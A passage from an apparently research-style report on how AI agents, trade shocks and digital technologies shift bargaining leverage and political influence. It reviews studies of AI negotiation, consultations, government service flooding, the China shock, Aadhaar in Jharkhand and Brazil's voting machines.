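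The two price effects nearly cancel out when both sides have the better model. By Anthropic's estimates, an Opus seller facing an Opus buyer would get only 23 cents more than a Haiku seller facing a Haiku buyer. On price, then, people gain by having a better agent than the other side, and may end up paying for upgrades just to stay level. The extra deals are different, because a sale that wouldn't otherwise have happened can benefit both sides. But Opus agents may have just reached some of those deals before Haiku agents could.

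Participants hardly seemed to notice this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

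Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realize they are worse off, but its evidence for this is thinner than its evidence on prices. With only 28 people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so some participants may well have noticed. On the other hand, participants could compare all four sets of results, whereas a customer in an ordinary market sees only the deal that went through.

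Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the experiment is good evidence that the weaker model caused worse prices in this market, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, spending money their employer had given them, and some asked their agents to be nice because the other side was a colleague. A landlord's agent that had seen every lease in the city might take much more than 13 percent, while a better agent might gain nothing in a shop with fixed prices.

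### Better models and better instructions

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model bought from and sold to every other, for 50 products at five buyer budgets. Three weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, took in 7 to 14 percent less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to itself. When the weaker models were the buyers, they paid 1 to 2 percent more.

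Zhu and colleagues found that using a weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers, but the losses in Project Deal were about the same in both roles. The gap between sellers and buyers may therefore come from Zhu and colleagues' setup, in which only the seller knew what the product had cost. If the gap holds more generally, farmers and freelancers have more to worry about than shoppers.

Weak agents were also more likely to exceed their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so about 12 percent of the time, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the risk fell on users with smaller budgets. When budgets were generous, agents tended to settle early, and some told the seller how much they had and then paid more than the retail price.

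These models are several generations old. Newer, cheaper ones may make fewer such mistakes, but a gap would remain between a company's best model and its budget version. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 simulation of supply-chain bargaining, GPT-5.2 earned $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $562. When they switched roles, GPT-5.2 earned $824 and GPT-5-mini earned $680. Their combined profit was about $1,500 both times, so the better model took a larger share without increasing the total.

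Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). A small supplier may face such an agent without having one of its own. *PieArena* (2026) found that the best AI agents negotiate about as well as students at an elite business school.

Giving everyone the same model would not make the results equal. In another 2025 experiment, reported in *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Although everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked, results varied at least as much as when people bargained themselves. The writers' personal characteristics explained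 about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about those characteristics. Imas and colleagues call skill at instructing agents "machine fluency" and think it could become a new source of inequality.

Imas and colleagues also found that better models made little difference, while Project Deal found that the model mattered and that telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not. The results probably differ because Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal, whereas Imas and colleagues' participants had to write a whole strategy themselves. If so, a good interview could make up for some of the difference in skill. Aggression may also be the wrong thing to ask for. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzed over 180,000 negotiations between agents and found that warm agents did better on every main measure, although dominant ones were especially good at claiming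 a larger share.

### Public consultations

Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft, let anyone comment on it, and respond to the significant comments. The right to comment is a kind of formal influence. It is also one of the main channels for lobbying, and is more visible than private meetings.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from the past ten years. Agencies do use them. Among comments that the researchers could match to a provision added after the consultation, 26 percent had contributed some of its wording. Law firms mostly raise legal objections and companies mostly discuss costs, the kinds of argument that agencies must address. Individuals raise a much wider range of concerns, which agencies find harder to deal with systematically.

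AI could help by turning a nurse's experience of night shifts into a precise comment on the relevant paragraph of a proposal. To test how well AI represents people, Spangher and colleagues had five models comment on 558 proposals and compared their comments with people's. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a point a person had made. When a model and a person addressed the same issue, most models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labor unions. About 5 percent of the AI points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of the human ones. Arguments from experience made up 5.8 percent of human points but only 0.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's.

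Asking the models to write as labor advocates did not remove the tilt toward industry. Human commenters were also relatively unsupportive of the unions' positions, but less so than the models. The tilt was much smaller in GPT-5, the most capable model tested, which agreed with unions 61 percent of the time and with industry 68 percent. It may be smaller still in later models.

A union's lawyer would probably spot the problem and rewrite the draft. Someone who asks a chatbot what to say about a new safety rule might not, and could end up politely requesting changes to a rule they would have opposed.

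Bots can also flood consultations with responses. In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about plans to restrict smoking and vaping. It received 118,756 responses and classified 90,835 as coming from bots, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), which summarizes a study by the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore. Nearly all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the remaining responses, 79.6 percent supported the plans, according to a newspaper report quoted in Black's *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (2026). If the government had counted every response, support would have fallen to roughly a fifth. It discarded the bot responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

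A simple script could have produced these responses, which contained only multiple-choice answers, although newspapers blamed AI. Maani and Gilmore could not verify the government's classification or identify the sender, who gained nothing. An AI agent today could write 90,000 different letters, which officials would find much harder to detect. If officials then trusted all letters less, a company could still ask for a meeting, but many citizens have no other way to reach officials.

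### Complaints and appeals

The strongest evidence for the hopeful view comes from offices that handle complaints and claims. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand to AI. Caseloads at some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, rose 55 percent in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the rise to AI-written claims. Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 last year, according to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian-language report *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*.

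Other things affect these numbers too, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the surges. But it plausibly could, since an agent can explain the rules, work out which benefits someone qualifies for, assemble the documents and keep track of deadlines. So far, most people seem to use AI only to write the text, which they then submit by hand.

Some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain complicated procedures because the complexity holds down the number of claims. A right to appeal costs such a government little if hardly anyone can face the paperwork. By handling the paperwork, cheap AI agents make it more expensive to refuse people, even those whose work nobody needs. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now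 get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. They also expect agents to find people with the same grievance and help them complain, or leave a service, together.

Beckett (2026), who writes about nicotine policy, often asks the European Commission for documents and sometimes waits months or years for an answer. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, he describes an agent he is building to file the requests for him.

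People with better resources can use the same technology. Claims companies, which take a cut of what they win for clients, have long sent complaints in bulk, and some now advertise their use of AI. Debt collectors could start suing over sums that were once too small to be worth pursuing. The 84 cases include challenges to other people's voter registrations in the United States. The figures on volume don't show how many of the new claims come from people who could never afford help before, or how many of those people win.

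Officials have to read all the complaints that people write with AI. Local government lawyers in Britain say that complaints that used to run to two pages are often ten times longer, and sometimes reach 200 pages, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*. When a backlog grows, everyone waits longer, including people who wrote their letters without AI.

### When is a weaker agent good enough?

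Cheap agents help weaker parties most when the law fixes what each person is owed. A widow who qualifies for a pension gets the same amount whether or not her neighbor has a better agent, so hers only has to be good enough to complete the claim. Stronger parties gain most from better agents when two sides are dividing a fixed sum, as in the used-car experiment, because each side's result depends on how its agent compares with the other's. Many disputes involve both fixed entitlements and bargaining. A tenant, for example, may have a clear right to repairs but still have to bargain over compensation.

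The effect also depends on what help people had before. If the landlord always had a lawyer and the tenant had nobody, even a mediocre agent for the tenant can narrow the gap. If neither had any help and only the landlord gets an agent, the gap widens.

The benefit can still disappear if offices respond badly to the extra claims. They can hire staff, use AI themselves or simplify their procedures, but charging a fee is quicker. Australia's government has considered reintroducing fees for freedom of information requests for this reason.

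Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office wrongly refuses someone a $300 payment. A lawyer would give them a 70 percent chance of winning an appeal but would charge $400, so they give up. A free AI agent gives them only a 40 percent chance, worth $120 on average, but using it takes an evening they value at $30, so an appeal is now worthwhile. If the office then introduces a $100 fee, the total cost rises to $130 and they give up again. A neighbor whose better agent gives them a 70 percent chance, worth $210, still appeals. The fee reduces the number of appeals by deterring the people with the weakest agents.

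Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity checks into the most exposed services before those services are overwhelmed. An office could then limit the number of requests per person without charging a fee, although people without a digital identity would need another way to submit requests.

Private companies can also refuse to deal with a customer's agent. Amazon and WhatsApp restrict automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on users' behalf. Pattison and colleagues see that case as a sign of an emerging legal standard that requires an agent to have permission from the platform as well as from its user. They propose instead that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, unless the platform can point to a concrete harm. Without a rule like this, a company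 could use agents to bargain with its customers while preventing those customers from using their own.

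## What happened to the leverage of deindustrialized regions?

Even without AI, a region can lose leverage when buyers elsewhere stop needing what its people make, as has happened to many factory towns in rich countries. In the best-documented case, China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American makers of furniture, textiles and home electronics soon faced much cheaper competitors. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson have spent over a decade studying how this "China shock" affected the places that had made such goods.

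*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007. That is modest for a country the size of the United States, but the losses were concentrated in a limited number of places. The jobs also paid unusually well for workers without a four-year degree. In 2000, 40 percent of these workers in manufacturing were among the top third of US earners, compared with 23 percent in other industries (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Places versus people*).

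### How to measure a region's exposure

Imports, new machines and recessions can all reduce factory employment at the same time, so national job figures can't show how much of the loss came from China. The China shock studies compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market. They calculate each zone's exposure by looking at what it made before the shock:

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the growth in Chinese imports as a share of the US market for its goods)

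Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese imports grow by 30 percent of the US furniture market and 2 percent of the paper market. A region with 20 percent of its workers in furniture and 10 percent in paper has an exposure of 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.2. A second region with those shares reversed has an exposure of 3.4. Both regions have the same share of workers in manufacturing, so if the first later does worse than the second, the general decline of factories is an unlikely explanation.

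Imports might also rise because Americans want more furniture, which would help American factories too. The economists therefore isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China, using the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. A change in American tastes wouldn't explain why Denmark and Australia were also buying more Chinese goods.

This method measures how regions more exposed to trade with China did relative to less exposed ones. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that the findings have been widely misunderstood, because they don't measure the overall effect of that trade on the United States. Hanson would probably agree with part of this, since he told the Brookings Institution that nothing in his 2021 paper with Autor and Dorn challenges the idea that free trade raises GDP. The limitation matters less for the question of influence, which depends on the comparison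 between regions.

### Places recovered better than people

The damage lasted much longer than economists had expected. The shock leveled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that exposed regions still had lower employment rates and lower income per person in 2019. Even under generous estimates of the savings from cheaper goods, a substantial fraction of regions appears to have become poorer in absolute terms, not just relative to the rest of a growing economy. Most of their residents could still meet basic needs, so this fell short of absolute disempowerment.

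*Places versus people* added records that follow individual workers from job to job. The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure, a typical difference between regions. The first three rows are in percentage points of the region's working-age population in 2000.

| Outcome | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
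| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The loss of factory jobs by 2019 was equivalent to about one manufacturing worker in seven. By then, exposed regions had more than replaced these jobs with work in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. But their population had grown faster than the number of jobs, so a smaller share of people were working. The estimated effect on that share is uncertain, and the true effect in 2019 could be zero.

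Most of the new jobs went to young people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job, rather than to the former industrial workers. Women and college graduates did especially well. About two-thirds of the growth was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of the national range.

Workers who were in manufacturing in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to have a job in 2010 for each standard deviation of exposure to the shock. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, so the shock left few of them permanently out of work. Their pay recovered less well. Workers who started in the middle third of earners were less likely to reach the top third, even if they stayed in manufacturing, and more likely to fall into the bottom third.

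Exposed factory workers became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave the hardest-hit regions. Autor and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including family ties, a lack of money for moving and cheaper local housing. Similar regions were also in trouble, so some workers may have had nowhere obvious to go. Staying probably weakened their bargaining position further, since employers have less reason to make concessions to workers who can't easily leave.

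None of these studies measures leverage directly, and a region can regain jobs without regaining leverage. A strike at a furniture factory may leave shops across the country short of tables, while a strike at restaurants in the same town would mainly affect local diners. If the town replaced its factory jobs with the same number of restaurant jobs, the rest of the country would have less to lose from a strike there.

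### Losing the union as well

Workers also lose leverage when they lose the organization that lets them stop work together. In the inequality from the pension example, this loss lowers p, the chance that a strike holds, and L may fall too. American private-sector unions have been shrinking for decades, partly because factories closed. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, note that changes in public policy have also been a major contributor.

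Factories and unions declined together, so the effects of losing each are hard to separate. State "right-to-work" laws make it easier to study unions separately. These laws let people in a unionized workplace stop paying the union, even though its contract still covers them. Supporters argue that nobody should have to fund an organization they oppose, while opponents say the laws encourage people to benefit from the union without helping to pay for it.

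Feigenbaum and colleagues compared neighboring counties across state borders where only one of the two states had adopted a right-to-work law. The counties had been similar beforehand. After the law passed, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 3.5 percentage points lower on the right-to-work side, and turnout was 2 to 3 points lower. The comparison covers elections from 1980 to 2016 and depends on seven states that changed their laws in that period.

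Unions in those states had less to spend on politics, partly because they had to work harder to keep their members. Their share of campaign contributions fell by about 1.25 percentage points. Workers outside the professions were less likely to report that anyone had contacted them about voting. Fewer legislators came from working-class backgrounds, and state policy moved to the right, including on minimum wages. The evidence on legislatures is weaker than the evidence on votes because researchers can compare votes between neighboring counties, but legislatures only between whole states, which differ more.

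The fall in turnout and in the number of working-class legislators is better evidence that workers lost influence than Democratic losses are, because many workers vote Republican. In the pension example, v, the penalty that votes and law impose, was separate from p. But weakening a union seems to reduce both, because the people who organize strikes often also remind their colleagues to vote.

Right-to-work laws may still have brought economic benefits. The Manhattan Institute's *Workers, Wages, and Economic Mobility* also compared border counties and found that the laws raised manufacturing's share of employment by 3.23 percentage points. Employment rates were 1.58 points higher on the right-to-work side, and there was no sign of lower wages. If both studies are right, some workers gained jobs but lost some political influence, which is a mild case of relative disempowerment.

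### How exposed regions voted

People in regions that had lost factories could still punish politicians at elections, and many did. In *Importing Political Polarization*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied US elections from 2000 to 2016 and found "strong though not definitive evidence" of a political realignment in areas exposed to import competition. In presidential elections, these areas shifted toward the Republican candidate. In congressional elections, moderate Democrats lost ground. Mostly white areas became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, and areas where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat.

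This split probably reduced what the votes could achieve. Two towns that had lost the same industry might have elected representatives who demanded the same help. If they instead elected people from opposite ends of the political spectrum, those representatives would have agreed on very little.

Voters in Western Europe made a similar shift to the right. According to Autor and colleagues, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2018 that local exposure to Chinese imports helped nationalist and isolationist parties there. Exposed parts of Germany also moved right, although Germany sold a great deal more to China in these years and lost fewer factory jobs to Chinese competition than the United States or Britain. A country's overall gains from trade do not seem to have won over voters in the regions that bore the losses.

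### What the votes bought

The United States has tried both helping displaced workers into new jobs and protecting the old ones. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from the 1960s, paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who had lost work to imports. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman estimated the program's effect by using differences in how often its investigators approved applications. Approved workers earned roughly $50,000 more over the following ten years, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. This is a good result for a retraining program, but Congress let the program's authority to accept new workers lapse in 2022.

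During 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration raised average tariffs on Chinese goods from 3.1 percent to 21.0 percent, partly to bring back factory jobs. The tariffs changed little under President Biden. *Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) tracks employment through 2023 in the regions whose industries the tariffs protected. It estimates that the tariffs raised the employment rate by 0.07 percentage points in the average region, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

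The tariffs reduced imports, and protected companies sold more. But at least half of the rise in sales came from higher prices, and the companies increased spending on machinery considerably more than spending on payroll. In the first two years, income per person rose by about $157 a year in the average region, but this gain later faded. Roughly two-thirds of it went to owners of capital.

The tariffs worked much better politically. Autor and colleagues estimate that they raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Many protected regions were in swing states. Without the effects of the trade war, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 and won Pennsylvania, and with it the election, by only about 4,000 votes. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they show why a campaign would take such regions seriously.

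Voters seem to have understood what they were getting. People in protected regions were no more likely than others to report that their household income had improved. In a 2019 poll, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60 percent agreed that American consumers were paying for them. Autor and colleagues conclude that voters were rewarding the president for confronting China. They also estimate a larger electoral gain in regions that the China shock had hit hard, 1.07 points compared with 0.46 elsewhere. But those regions had more than twice as much tariff protection, which could explain the difference on its own.

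The pension example was based on the assumption that a government could avoid losing votes only by granting what people asked for. The tariffs suggest that publicly taking their side is a cheaper way to keep their votes. A politician who can win a region's votes this way has less reason to find out what would raise its wages. Farmers, who have long remained politically strong despite their shrinking share of the workforce, also got money. When China retaliated with tariffs on American crops, the government paid farmers more than $23 billion in under two years, and employment rose in the places that received the money.

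There is less evidence on other remedies. The tariff increases that began in 2025 fall outside the period Autor and colleagues studied. Hanson has suggested higher unemployment payments, tax credits for low earners and local training in regions that suffer a shock, but Autor and colleagues note that little research has tested whether such regional policies work. This spending would help newcomers as well as the people who lost their jobs, since both live in the same places.

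The most dependable support for these regions may have come from programs unrelated to trade. Autor and colleagues suggest that as former factory workers retired where they were, their Social Security pensions and Medicare health insurance brought in federal money, which paid for many of the new jobs in clinics and hospitals. They have not tested this explanation. If it is correct, the regions received this support through a legal entitlement and did not have to bargain for it. Local services had no such protection, because import competition reduced local tax revenue and councils could therefore provide less.

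### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI could reduce a region's leverage by reducing hiring, as happened in manufacturing. Autor and colleagues attribute 56 percent of the long-run decline in manufacturing employment in exposed regions to fewer young people starting factory work. An accounting firm that adopts AI might likewise keep its present staff and stop hiring graduates. There would be no layoffs to protest against, and the people most affected would never have been members of the union.

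If governments shield local firms from foreign AI companies, those firms won't necessarily keep needing people. A protected insurer could spend its extra profits on its own AI, much as the manufacturers protected by the tariffs bought machines.

The greatest difference is that displaced factory workers, and especially their children, could find other work. Imports competed with certain goods, while hospitals, schools and restaurants kept hiring. College graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net jobs that exposed regions gained by 2019, and many graduates do the kind of office work that generative AI can already do. If AI replaced people in most cognitive work, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, retraining for an office job would help much less. Care work might still grow, but public money pays for much of it. Social Security depends mainly on a wage tax, so a nationwide fall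 in wages would weaken one of the programs that helped these regions through a local shock.

AI could also give regions less time to recover. The surge in Chinese imports was mostly over within seven years, but the exposed regions took more than a decade to regain their former number of jobs. AI keeps improving, so a region might have to adjust to the next change before it has recovered from the last.

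American factory regions also kept their votes, and many of them were in states that decided presidential elections. Office workers displaced by AI would keep their votes too, but could have much less influence on elections if they lived mainly in large cities that always elect the same party. Workers in countries outside the AI frontier would have no vote where the main decisions were made. A laid-off machinist in Wisconsin can help choose the president who sets American trade policy, but a laid-off call-center worker in Manila cannot. Indian weavers similarly had no vote in British elections when they lost customers to machine-made cloth.

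## Did earlier digital divides cost people their say?

Factory towns lost leverage because buyers found other suppliers. People can also fall behind because a technology reaches them late or because they make little use of it. This has happened with steam engines, electricity and the internet, and economists have traced its effect on incomes over two centuries. The effect on influence is harder to trace, but a few studies come close to measuring it, including some on governments that replaced paper procedures with electronic ones.

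### Late arrival and light use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) distinguish two ways a country can trail the leaders. The *adoption lag* is the time a technology takes to arrive, and *intensity of use* is how much the country uses it after that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rich country gets its first tractors in 1920 and ends up with 40 for every 1,000 farm workers. A second country gets tractors only in 1950 but also ends up with 40, so it is behind for a generation and then catches up. A third gets them in 1925 but never has more than 10, so its farms stay less productive even though it had hardly any lag.

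Comin and Mestieri found that the difference in lags between rich and poor countries has shrunk, while the difference in intensity has grown. Lags account for a significant part of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, and intensity accounts for the widening in the twentieth. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that the two patterns account for 80 percent of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820. That figure comes from a model of adoption and growth and doesn't establish causation, since a country may buy few tractors because it is poor.

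By historical standards, AI has almost no adoption lag. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This comparison slightly overstates AI's reach, because middle-income countries are not the poorest and have well over half of the world's people.

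Countries may differ much more in how intensively they use AI, which Microsoft's adoption rates barely capture because they count light and heavy users alike. Intensive use depends on infrastructure, skills and institutions that the World Bank finds lacking in many developing countries. Some of these take decades to build, so the gap in intensity could persist long after AI has arrived everywhere.

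Adopting a technology late matters for influence mainly if others settle the rules or buy up the assets in the meantime. Using it only lightly does more lasting damage to what a country can offer foreign companies, although local employers then still need their staff.

### Jobs, protests and trust in government

National figures don't show what a connection does for the people who get one. Around 2010, undersea cables brought fast internet to one African country after another. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) used this gradual arrival to estimate the effect on jobs. It compared places close to the land cables that carry the signal inland with places farther away, before and after the undersea cable arrived. If, for example, employment rose from 60 to 66 percent near the land cables and from 58 to 60 percent farther away, the estimated effect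 would be 4 percentage points, assuming employment near the cables would otherwise have risen by 2 points too.

Hjort and Poulsen's data covered 12 countries and suggested that fast internet led to large gains in employment. Most of the new employment was in higher-skill occupations, but less educated workers also became more likely to have a job. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that jobs had moved from unconnected places to connected ones. If that is right, people without fast internet fell behind their connected neighbors but did not lose work to them.

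Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of these results from the original files. But the results largely did not hold up when Roodman (2024), in a comment also titled *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, changed some of the choices behind them. He placed the surveyed locations on the map differently, corrected for a change of satellite that affected data on nighttime lights, and redrew the zone that counts as connected. He argues that the original zone has no clear technological basis and is narrower than nearly all the data sources can resolve, so some people may have been wrongly counted as connected or unconnected. Less educated workers may still have gained from fast internet, but Hjort and Poulsen's study is now weak evidence that they did.

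Mobile phones helped people act together. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2019) combined maps of mobile coverage across Africa between 1998 and 2012 with data on where protests happened and who took part. Coverage led to more protest, but only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking part. When a group had a reason to withhold its cooperation, phones raised its chance of managing to do so, which is p in the pension example.

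Making a call requires no literacy, so poorly educated people could also benefit if they could afford a phone and lived within signal range. Manacorda and Tesei conclude that digital technology could promote democratic progress if people use it appropriately. That is plausible, but a count of protests doesn't show how often governments made concessions.

The spread of 3G, an early form of mobile broadband, also generally lowered confidence in government, according to *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2022). 3G seems to have helped people learn how corrupt their government was. Corruption incidents and the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, did more to convince people that their government was corrupt in regions with 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised confidence.

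In Europe, governing parties lost votes as mobile broadband expanded. Anti-establishment populist parties gained votes, but other opposition parties did not. Better-informed voters probably gave politicians more reason to fear scandals, which would raise v, the penalty that votes and law impose. As with tariffs, this doesn't settle whether the new parties served those voters any better.

These studies show advantages for connected people more clearly than losses for everyone else. A villager without internet could still go to a government office in person, fill in a form and vote. The danger of losing a say is greater when the office moves online and ends the in-person procedure.

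### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India sells subsidized food to poor households through licensed shops, and some of it has long gone missing on the way. To reduce theft, the state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which scanners checked against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system.

Aadhaar has brought many people into contact with the state. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, cite a 2019 report in which 95 percent of adults had an Aadhaar number. For 8 percent of people, it was their first form of identification. In a large national survey, 49 percent of respondents had used it to access a service for the first time.

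The same three economists tested the fingerprint requirement in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025). Some areas, chosen at random, introduced it earlier than others, so the economists could compare households that had to scan a fingerprint with similar households that did not yet. At first, the requirement did not reduce theft. Most households still got their food, with slightly more trouble, but those that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number received about 10 percent less on average.

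Jharkhand then began using the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced new deliveries by that amount. Theft fell considerably, but customers also received less grain. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million people with a legitimate claim lost access to their benefits at some point. The evidence on this second stage is weaker than the evidence on the first because it relies on the timing of the policy rather than random assignment.

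The economist Jean Drèze and two co-authors think this account is too kind to the reforms. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, they argue that the deliveries policy was short-lived and that the overall result was "pain without gain". An earlier survey by Drèze and other colleagues covered about 1,000 households in 32 Jharkhand villages. It put wrongful exclusion as high as 20 percent where every sale required a fingerprint, according to Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude*. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the survey measured how many people went without in particular villages, while the experiment estimated the requirement's effect. Both sides agree that rightful recipients lost food.

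The results were poor partly because a fingerprint prevents only some kinds of theft. As Muralidharan and colleagues explain, it can stop a shopkeeper from claiming grain for a customer who doesn't exist, but not from scanning a real customer's finger and then handing over four kilos instead of five. In theory, the customer gains some leverage because she can refuse to scan until she sees the full ration. Muralidharan and colleagues say it is an open question whether this works in practice. A hungry customer may not be able to refuse for long.

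In Jharkhand, people whose fingerprint scans failed could receive a one-time password on their phone instead, but few recipients had a working number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record. Some people had to make several trips to collect their rations. Newspapers also reported starvation deaths in households that had lost their rations because they could not link an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

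Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, did much better with biometric payments for pensions and public works jobs. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Building State Capacity*, randomized the order in which 158 sub-districts with 19 million people got the new system. Public works payments became faster and less corrupt, and people kept their access to the program. If a scan failed, staff could take a fingerprint on paper or a trusted local official could vouch for the recipient, which seems to have prevented much of the exclusion. The rollout was also incomplete, so some people presumably kept collecting their money the old way.

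### Voting machines in Brazil

Brazil's paper ballots were difficult for anyone who read poorly. In 1998, a voter in the state of São Paulo had to pick one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature and write the candidate's name or five-digit number on the right ballot. The instructions were written, but 23 percent of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Since voting was compulsory for most adults, many of those who couldn't turned out anyway. About a quarter of all ballots for state legislatures were blank or invalid.

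In the mid-1990s, the electoral authority developed a machine with a keypad like a telephone's. Voters typed a candidate's number, which they could copy from a campaign flyer, and saw the candidate's name, party and photograph before confirming. If no candidate had that number, the machine displayed a warning. It also took voters through the offices one at a time.

The country did not have enough machines for every municipality in 1998, so with few exceptions only those with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just below and just above this cutoff. They had similar incomes, schooling and literacy, so a sudden difference at the cutoff was probably due to the machines. The table shows his estimates of the share of votes that were valid in state legislature elections.

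| Election | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 69.7% (paper) | 68.4% (paper) |
| 1998 | 78.0% (paper) | 89.8% (machines) |
| 2002 | 92.1% (machines) | 92.6% (machines) |

Only the 1998 difference, of nearly 12 percentage points, is statistically distinguishable from zero. Turnout was the same on both sides, so the machines made more of people's votes count rather than drawing more people to the polls. The effect was about 15 points in municipalities with above-median illiteracy and 9 points in the rest. Left-wing parties also seem to have gained, although this estimate is less certain.

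Fujiwara then looked at whether the extra votes had changed state policy. In a state where 80 percent of voters lived in municipalities above the cutoff, those voters switched to machines in 1998 and the rest switched in 2002. In a state with only 20 percent above the cutoff, most voters switched in 2002. If the machines affected spending, it should have changed faster in the first state after the 1998 election and faster in the second after the 2002 election. Health care spending followed this pattern, and few other causes would have produced the same reversal at the same times.

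Health care was a useful test because poorer Brazilians relied mostly on the public system, while richer ones were more likely to use private doctors. Fujiwara estimates that a complete switch to voting machines raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, an increase of about a third. Total spending did not clearly change, and the extra money for health care seems to have come from administration. Among mothers without primary schooling, the share who had at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by about half a point, from an average of 7.7 percent. More educated mothers saw no such improvement. The health estimates are less precise than the voting estimates, partly because Brazil has only 27 states.

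These people gained because politicians could now win or lose with their ballots. They already had the legal right to vote, and the machines didn't make their work more valuable. In the terms of the pension example, v rose while L stayed the same, and that was enough to shift a substantial amount of money. But poorer Brazilians still worked and paid taxes, so the result doesn't show what votes could achieve for people with no leverage.

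### What happened to people who couldn't use the system

Neither government set out to give poor people more influence. Brazil's electoral authority wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply, and the machine's head designer called the fall in invalid votes "a surprise". But the authority deliberately made the machine easy to use. Someone who could recognize a photograph and use a telephone could vote with it, and the government explained it on television and radio.

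Mistakes were also easier to fix in Brazil than in Jharkhand. A Brazilian who typed the wrong number got a warning and could start again. A household in Jharkhand that had no Aadhaar number on its ration card, or whose phone number was out of date, couldn't solve the problem by trying again.

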